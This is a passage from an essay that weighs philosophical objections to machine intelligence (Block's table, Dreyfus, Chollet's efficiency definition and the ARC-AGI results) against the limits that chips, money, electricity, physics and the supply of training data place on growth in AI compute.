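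Nadin, who holds that computation is closed to meaning, makes the stronger claim that computers can only mimic the creative side of life, and that they react to what has happened whereas living things anticipate. It is hard to say what result would count against this claim, although it sounds like a limit on ability. A language model anticipates the next token in the ordinary sense of the word, and mimicry would not make a new proof less valid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that the company began releasing in September 2026, reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

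Nadin also appeals to the halting problem. No mechanical procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. He argues that people do not get caught in endless loops because they understand what they are doing and stop when they have succeeded or see that they can't. But a programmer can easily make a computer give up after an hour. The halting problem is about predicting whether any given program will stop, and nobody has shown that people can always do that either. For example, a short program that searches for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) will stop if one exists, and mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether one does.

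### Block's table

The man in the Chinese room follows complicated rules, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that does almost no processing. A very large team writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which everything one party says is sensible, and the machine stores them all. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.

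This machine would pass any hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Block nevertheless says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply it gives. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's excellent games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

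If Block is right, two systems could respond identically to everything and still differ in intelligence because they produce their responses differently. That is a serious problem for the strict identity premise, since his machine has more data than anyone could ever use. Block accepts that computers could be intelligent. He expects that an intelligent machine would need mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and those could be computations too. In his view, the machine he describes is not intelligent because it is organised in the wrong way.

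The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, tries to keep the table small by restricting the judge mostly to 10,000 common words and to short messages. The judge still has about $10^{367}$ possible messages at each turn. If each took up the smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful, a cubic Planck length, the universe would have room for about $10^{185}$. Fifty exchanges would require a table with more than $10^{18,000}$ entries. (McDermott prints $10^{17,500}$, which seems to be a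 slip in the multiplication.)

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is analysing the concept of intelligence. He is right for that purpose, but the table gives much less reason to doubt the intelligence of real machines. A language model with a trillion ($10^{12}$) parameters has to handle at least $10^{1500}$ conversations, so it cannot have stored them one by one and must use patterns that they share. Shieber (2006) uses similar considerations to defend the Turing test. He argues that passing it can show more than good behaviour if we accept statistical rather than logical proof and make weak assumptions about which machines could exist.

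McDermott also doubts that the table would have to be unintelligent. Someone could generate it automatically from an intelligent program by working out in advance what the program would say in every case. Programmers often do this on a small scale when they store results to avoid recalculating them. He sees no reason why the stored version should lack mental states that the original had. This argument is less convincing than his arithmetic, because it seems natural to say that the thinking happened while the table was being built and that the table only plays it back.

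The practical danger is partial lookup, where a system can do very well on a test without storing every possible question, as long as the questions are similar enough to ones it was trained on.

### Know-how, guesses and creativity

Searle and Block both give their machines perfect answers. Other critics doubt that a machine could produce them.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that human skill is largely know-how that nobody can turn into rules. An experienced driver slows down for a bend without consulting a rule about speed and curvature, and would probably struggle to state one. According to Nadin, Dreyfus thought it was misleading to compare the mind to software, or to assume that thinking consists of algorithms working on symbols.

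The history of expert systems, programs that contained the rules of human specialists, largely supports his view. In American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis describe one that configured orders for a computer manufacturer and saved it an estimated $25 million a year. But builders of other systems often found that experts could not explain what they knew. The Cyc project has collected millions of common-sense facts since 1984, yet Denning and Lewis report that it has never made an expert system behave like a person.

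Machine learning avoids this difficulty because nobody has to state the rules behind a skill. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself. Denning and Lewis report that it reached grandmaster level in chess in nine hours and mastered Go in thirteen days. Its skill is very like know-how, because no programmer wrote it down and nobody can easily read it from the parameters. Dreyfus's objection to the AI of his day therefore became a good argument for learning from data. But he also believed that human know-how depends on having a body and living among other people, and success at board games does not test that.

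Dreyfus's other main argument was against the first-step fallacy, his term for the belief that an early success must lie on a continuous path to the final goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, for example, Chollet (2019) quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who noted that human chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a chess program would need these general abilities too, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through possible moves.

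This is a good warning against careless extrapolation, but it does not establish a limit. The monkey fails because trees end, and the fallacy does not show where progress in machine learning would end. It is also a weaker objection to present systems than to chess programs. OpenAI reports leading results for a single model in software engineering, science, web browsing and office work, so success is at least no longer confined to one narrow task.

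The computer scientist Erik Larson thinks that machine learning lacks a kind of inference called abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain makes lawns wet, it is raining, so the lawn will be wet. Induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction guesses an explanation for an observation: the lawn is wet, so perhaps it rained or a pipe burst. In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson argues that machine learning is a form of induction, that common sense depends on abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

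Every program that Solomonoff's predictor tries is a possible explanation of how the data came about. But the predictor tries all of them, so it does not help with Larson's problem of how to think of a good explanation.

The results from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small video games without instructions, are more informative. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a setup that also let it run code, it began one maze game with a program for finding its way around. It then added rules for combat, built a model of how the patrols moved, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

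Guessing a rule that would explain an observation and then testing the guess is abduction by any ordinary standard. But the games have fixed rules and no element of chance, so a correct explanation always exists, which a detective can't count on. Larson could fairly narrow his claim to say that machines are poor at guessing explanations in open-ended situations. That would be a much weaker objection, and further testing could settle it.

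Denning and Lewis make the most sweeping claim, that "human intelligence is not computable", a conclusion they call "tantalizing". Two of their reasons are that creativity seems to depend on many people judging new possibilities, and that much of what people think they know is spread across their social networks. They also rank machines by what they can learn. The ranking rises from simple automation at level 0 through rule-based systems, learning from labelled examples, learning without a trainer, and large groups of interacting agents. Creative machines are at level 5, and machines that think, understand and are conscious are at level 6. In 2019 they found no working machine at either of these top two levels.

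This falls far short of showing that intelligence is uncomputable, which would require a proof like the one that no program can calculate Solomonoff's sum. The absence of a creative machine in 2019 is not such a proof, and Denning and Lewis never specify a function that machines at the top levels would have to compute. AI systems have since contributed new mathematics, which makes it hard to say that no machine belongs at level 5. Denning and Lewis's point about society is better, because language models learn from what millions of people have written to one another. In a sense the models' intelligence is borrowed, although people borrow most of what they know in the same way.

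### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objects to treating skill as a measure of intelligence. When a person plays excellent chess, others can safely infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

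To show how little intelligence this might take, he describes a learner that stores every situation it has seen together with the right action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and takes the same action. This is a version of Block's table that people can build. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling anything unlike its examples.

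Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task within the chosen range, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill required, and $\omega_T$ is the value that people place on reaching it.
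- $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to the required level, and $p_C$ is the probability that training takes that course.
- $P$ (priors) is the fraction of the shortest good solution that the system contains before training starts.
- $E$ (experience) is the amount of relevant information in the training that is new to the system, divided by the length of that solution.
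- $GD$ (generalisation difficulty) is the fraction of the solution that remains to be found even with the system's initial state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Suppose that two programs are learning a new card game, and that the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both learners start with 200 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$. Each practice game offers a learner 40 bits of relevant information that it has not yet absorbed. The fast learner plays well after 10 games, which gives $E = 400/1000 = 0.4$. The slow learner takes in so little each time that it needs 100 games, and because the same information keeps being new to it, $E = 4$. If $GD$ is 0.4 for both, then leaving out the value of the skill, which is the same for both, they score

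$$\frac{0.4}{0.2+0.4} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.2+4} \approx 0.095$$

The two programs now play equally well, but the fast learner is seven times as intelligent. If a developer wrote the whole strategy into a third program, $P$ would be 1 and nothing would remain to generalise. $GD$ would then be 0, so the program would score zero however well it played.

Chollet's formula contains only programs and quantities of information, so it introduces nothing beyond data and computation. But he rejects the idea that using more of them makes a system more intelligent. He presents his definition as a useful one, not the one true definition. Someone who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease may reasonably care more about a machine's skill than about how efficiently the machine acquired it.

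He grants that skill has no ceiling on tasks with unlimited data. His argument against unlimited machine learning applies where data are scarce or the situation is new. His example in 2019 was driving, for which one study had found that 30 million training situations were not enough. Computation has a smaller role in his account. The main formula leaves it out, and he mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy only as possible additions.

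### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this kind of efficiency. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The tasks assume only a basic grasp of objects, goals, counting and geometry, which people have from early childhood. Every task is different, and some stay private so that developers can't prepare for them.

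For years, making language models bigger hardly improved their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 per cent in 2024, although a typical person can solve most of the tasks. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent at a cost of roughly $20 a task. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5 per cent. The tested version had trained on most of the public training tasks, but not on the test tasks.

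Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but he did not consider o3 to be AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected o3 to score below 30 per cent on the benchmark's harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. That test appeared in 2025, and the publicly released version of o3 scored about 3 per cent on it.

Efficiency matters in interpreting all these scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Even a perfect score may not establish that a system has acquired a skill. Models have nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to reuse it on closely related problems. People generally can reuse a rule in this way.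 For example, someone who has worked out a rule can usually tell whether another person's answer follows it.

ARC-AGI-3, the test with games, measures efficiency more directly by counting the actions a player takes to finish each level. The test came out in March, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it in September (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). The score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, published scores and total costs for both.

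| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 points higher and cost a third less when it could keep its earlier reasoning. This is good evidence that organisation matters as well as quantity. However, the improvement came from ordinary software, which weakens the case that organisation is a lasting barrier.

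ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used experience very efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra was rather expensive, however. Its best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 attempts by people at the organisers' rate of about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

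This doesn't establish that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. The number of actions is a fair stand-in for $E$, but his formula also includes $P$, which covers what Astra retained from an enormous amount of training. Only knowledge relevant to the games would count against it, such as anything it had learned about mazes and patrols, but not French history. Nobody can calculate how much relevant knowledge it had, because $P$ depends on Kolmogorov complexity. In 2019 Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, which a trained language model and a person don't have.

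Still, the result is hard to reconcile with his description of 2019's deep learning as conceptually similar to a lookup table that finds the nearest stored example. He accepted that later methods might generalise better, but said that high skill alone would not show that they did. Learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need is the kind of evidence he asked for.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that it is AGI. Chollet reviewed the text before publication. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover only a small part of that. They are short, with fixed rules and definite goals. The organisers announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which partly answers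 a sceptic's possible complaint that they keep moving the target. They are now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

### Which objections would limit ability

Searle and Block both assume a machine whose answers are as good as a person's, so both could be right even if there is nothing that machines cannot do. Their arguments concern the identity premise, and Block's table is a good reason to reject the strict form of that premise. Nadin's claim about meaning also concerns the premise, rather than what machines can do, unless he can name a task at which computers will always fail.

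If Dreyfus, Larson or Denning and Lewis were right about know-how, abduction or uncomputability, some abilities would stay out of reach however much data and compute a system had. The results of 2026 count heavily against the strong versions of these claims, although they leave bodily skill and open-ended explanation largely untested. The argument from the first-step fallacy, by contrast, limits only how confidently anyone can forecast from past success.

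If Chollet is right, inefficient learning limits ability more in practice than in principle. By his account, even a very inefficient learner can reach any level of skill at a task if it gets enough data. It stops improving when the data run out or cost too much, and a more efficient learner stops later. How much inefficiency matters therefore depends on how long the supply of data and compute can keep growing.

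## Moore's law and the growth of computing power for AI

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks what goes into AI systems. Most of this growth has causes other than Moore's law, although people often attribute it to that law. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows only eightfold in six years. The growth premise therefore depends on whether the other causes can continue.

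### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about the cheapest way to make electronic components. Packing more components onto a chip spreads the cost of the chip over more of them, but raises the risk that one faulty component ruins it, so each component costs least at some particular number per chip. Moore noticed that this number had been doubling every year and guessed that it would keep doing so for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. He later called this a "wild extrapolation". In 1975 he revised the forecast, expecting the pace to slow to one doubling every two years from about 1980.

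The slower pace has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, an increase of 25 doublings in 51 years. But the H100 has nearly 70 times the area, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Chips can't grow much larger, because the machines that print the circuits can expose an area only slightly bigger than an H100 at one time.

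Chip makers used Moore's law as a target when they planned their research, and it held partly because they worked hard to meet that target. The laws of physics did not require chips to improve at this rate.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, for reasons that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained in 1974. A transistor that switches $f$ times a second uses a power of roughly

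$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $V$ is the voltage and $C$ is the capacitance, the charge that the transistor takes on for each volt. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power drops to $0.7 \times 0.7^2 / 0.7 = 0.49$ of the old figure, and its area drops to 0.49 as well. The same piece of silicon then holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gets no hotter.

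Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when off, and this leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the turn-on voltage by a tenth of a volt or less. If the voltage stays fixed and clock speeds keep rising, another shrink halves each transistor's area but not its power use, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers chose to hold clock speeds down. Desktop processors reached nearly 4 gigahertz (4 billion cycles a second) in 2004, and the fastest today reach about 6. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the H100's clock speed as 1.83 gigahertz.

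The H100 is nevertheless far more powerful than any processor of 2004, because it does about 540,000 arithmetic operations at every tick. Language models suit this kind of chip because nearly all their computation consists of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), and the chip can calculate each entry of the result without waiting for the others.

Some steps in a computation can't start until earlier ones finish. If these steps take up 5 per cent of a job's running time on one processor, even an unlimited number of processors can't finish the job more than 20 times faster. A model that reasons at length has to produce each token before it can calculate the next one. Chips also have to exchange results. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 chip, so a signal needs at least 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre hall. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow,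 moving data can come to take up most of the time, and adding chips then brings diminishing returns.

### Three sources of growth

Better chips are one of three factors in the growth of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast each factor has been growing, and the last column shows their figures compounded.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
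|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |

They round the product down to 10 times a year, which compounds to a factor of 10 billion over a decade. Either way, better hardware contributes only about 6 of the 35 doublings, while spending contributes 13 and algorithms 16.

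Moore's law explains only part of the improvement in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) attributes recent gains to denser transistors, better chip designs and less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which makes chips up to roughly eight times faster, but there is little or no room to go further.

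Hardware has also improved unevenly. Since 2023, the computation that a dollar buys has grown at an annual rate of 49 per cent, but it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years. Over ten years, the recent rate would multiply it by 54 and the long-run rate by 16.

Keeping up even this pace takes more and more work. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that Moore's law now requires about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. This is a problem for Kurzweil's equations, which assume that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. Genewein and colleagues argue that if AI systems could do the research, a company might run 20 times as many within weeks, whereas training people takes years. That would help with the thinking, but the AI systems would still have to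 wait for experiments and factories, and would compete for the same chips.

Algorithmic progress has contributed more than either of the other factors, but it does not support the premise that the supply of compute will keep growing. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given result without adding to the supply. This is a reason to think that AI could keep improving even if the supply stopped growing.

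### Money, electricity and chips

Rising spending has driven most of the growth in physical compute, and it is the least sustainable factor. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while training costs for the largest models have risen about 3.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 is close to the annual improvement in chips.

Companies' yearly capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the entire world economy, roughly $120 trillion a year, in just over five years. Financing is already getting harder. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, a company has to borrow, sell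 shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate. AI developers are also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A slowdown was likely, because the 2023 figure reflected a rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Growth may have slowed further since, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Still, the drop since 2023 does not fit Kurzweil's double exponential, which would require the growth rate itself to keep rising.

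These figures measure raw arithmetic and may understate what the new chips can do. Over one year, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

The compute used by the largest training runs can grow faster than the total supply only for a while. If training compute rises fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. Starting from 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, that share would reach 100 per cent in less than seven years. Epoch AI concludes that the overall build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, and that this would require dramatic economic changes.

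However much AI companies spend, they can't buy more chips than factories can make. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, which in late 2025 were perhaps the memory makers. Such shortages are temporary because high prices encourage suppliers to expand, but a new factory takes years to build.

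Electricity is harder to work around. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 megawatts, but it has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips.

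Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Planned sites suggest a slower pace. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about eleven months. Another site could still surpass Hyperion, because companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years.

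In late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 29 per cent a year, doubling every 2.7 years. (Epoch AI also gives a figure of 40 per cent, which would mean doubling in about two years.) If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 29 per cent, electricity use grows about 1.9-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, electricity use would pass the world's average electricity generation, about 3,500 gigawatts, in a little over seven years.

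These constraints will slow the growth of compute, probably within a decade, but will not stop it. If spending levels off and only hardware keeps improving, at 1.5 times a year, the compute that companies can buy each year will still double every 1.7 years. A tenfold increase will take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half at the rate that compute for training runs has grown recently. If Altman is right that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, each equal gain in intelligence will then take about four times as long, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

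### The physical limits of computation

Physics also sets a limit on how efficient chips can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = k T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has only one possible state. Total disorder can't decrease, so the surroundings must gain what the bit has lost. At room temperature, Landauer's bound is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

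*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one of the most advanced transistors needs 3 to 5 $\times 10^{-17}$ joules to switch. This is more than 10,000 times Landauer's bound, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Ordinary digital chips can't close most of that gap, because near the bound heat would keep flipping bits at random. Reliable switching takes about $100\,kT$, or $4 \times 10^{-19}$ joules, which leaves room for roughly a hundredfold improvement. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so chips designed for them might be able to use even less.

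Better transistors alone would not be enough, because moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, one operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is $10^{-12}$ joules), while fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much.

Ho and colleagues add up the minimum energy that present-day (CMOS) chips need for switching and wiring and lose through leakage. They estimate a ceiling of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Reaching this ceiling would take between seven and eight doublings, so if efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach it in about 2044. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range would put the date anywhere from the early 2030s to the mid-2050s.

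Reversible computing could in principle get around this limit. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything could use less energy per step. But the hardware would need a complete redesign, and nobody has built a competitive reversible computer.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the limit on the whole planet's computation at $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year, based on the ceiling on chip efficiency and 1 per cent of the Earth's yearly energy budget. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The limit would therefore allow 400 billion such runs a year, but if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will need the whole amount about 17 years after Grok 4.

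The exact ceiling hardly matters at this rate of growth. With less efficient chips and the world's current energy use, *GATE* gives a ceiling of $8 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP a year. With very efficient chips and the Earth's entire energy budget, the ceiling is $5 \times 10^{41}$, about six million times higher. Fivefold annual growth would reach the lower ceiling in 12 years and the higher one in 21.

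The ultimate limits are much further off. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics and $E = mc^2$ that matter can process at most $mc^2/h$ bits a second, where $m$ is its mass and $h$ is Planck's constant. This is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for each kilogram. Even this rate is too low for some brute-force searches. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the age of the Earth, could process about $10^{92}$ bits. If it needed only one bit for each chess position, it could examine every line of play to a depth of about 60 half-moves, and many games last longer.

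The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) worked out a similar limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop that turned all its mass into energy for computing. It would perform about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second and hold about $10^{31}$ bits, at a temperature of around a billion degrees. Nobody could build or use such a machine, so it is an upper limit on what any computer could do, not a forecast. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. If that figure doubled every two years, it would take about 240 years to match Lloyd's laptop. This fits Kurzweil's expectation that physical limits would start to matter within a couple of centuries. The evidence about money and electricity suggests that growth at today's pace will end much sooner.

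### How much computing power does a brain have?

Many people who expect intelligence to follow from computing power use the brain as a yardstick. In his 1998 paper, Moravec started from the retina, because researchers had written programs that did roughly the same job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting on an edge or a movement in one small part of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each of these reports, so matching the retina takes

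$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied and got $10^{14}$. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s.

The estimate is clever, but it assumes that programs could imitate the rest of the brain as efficiently as they imitate the retina. He had no way to check this assumption, because nobody had written a program that did the work of the frontal lobes.

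Joseph Carlsmith (2020), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One method counts the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross them every second. If reproducing each signal's effect takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain is equivalent to $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Another method uses Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second.

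Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is, more likely than not, enough to do what the brain does, and that more than $10^{21}$ is unlikely to be necessary. He added that this would also require the right software, which might be very hard to create.

By his central figure, a single H100 already has about as much computing power as a brain, although it uses some 35 times as much electricity. Companies had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, most of which do not seem to be thinking. Running power alone clearly isn't enough, so a fairer comparison includes learning. A person who lives for a billion seconds, about 32 years, uses

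$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in all. Colossus 2, running at full speed, could do this much computation in about eleven minutes.

Google's language model PaLM took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train in 2022, more than the lifetime total, and nobody regarded it as generally intelligent. Grok 4 took about 500 times the lifetime total, and other developers have probably done larger training runs without disclosing their size. If Carlsmith's central figure is roughly right, then doing as much computation as a person does while growing up and learning a profession isn't enough to make a machine as intelligent as a person, and Moravec's 1976 explanation that AI disappoints because its machines are too weak no longer works.

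Someone could reply that the estimate is too low. At $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, the top of the range from counting signals, a lifetime comes to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which Grok 4's training compute also exceeds. At $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to $10^{30}$ FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, it would close that gap in less than five years, so this objection may soon fail.

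A better reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is not a set of random parameters. It comes with instincts, senses that work and an arrangement of cells that makes learning easy, all of which natural selection found over hundreds of millions of years. Training a model from random parameters has to do some of this work as well. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made a rough estimate of evolution's share in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that about $10^{21}$ small animals were alive at any one time, each with a nervous system that did about $10^4$ FLOP per second. Over about $10^{16}$ seconds, this gives

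$$10^{21} \times 10^4 \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

This would easily explain why $10^{24}$ FLOP was not enough, but it also weakens the case for expecting growth in compute to close the gap. At the central estimate of the ceiling on computing power in *GATE*, all the world's computers together would need 500 years to perform $10^{41}$ FLOP.

Engineers almost certainly don't have to repeat all of evolution's computation. Most of the animals involved were finding food and avoiding predators, and natural selection got very little information from each beyond whether it left offspring. Training is a far more efficient way to search because it corrects every parameter at each step. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it concerns the brain. That limits how much of the brain's design can be inherited, although it doesn't show how hard that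 design was to find.

The total of $10^{41}$ is therefore best seen as a very loose upper estimate, while $10^{24}$ omits evolution's contribution. Nobody knows where the right number lies between them. Language models also benefit from some of evolution's work without repeating it, because they learn from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped.

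## Whether the supply of data can keep growing

Data have no equivalent of Moore's law. A faster chip can copy, sort and filter text more quickly, but it doesn't make anyone write more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. At 3 per cent, the stock of text takes 23 years to double. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* (2024) quotes a higher estimate of 7 per cent from Epoch AI's director, at which the stock would still take ten years to double.

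The amount of data developers used grew exponentially for a long time, by a factor of about 2.4 a year, because each new model was trained on a larger share of what people had already written. Growth of this kind can continue only until models are trained on all the text that exists.

### When public text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the size of the stock. They started from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each page and 4 bytes to a token:

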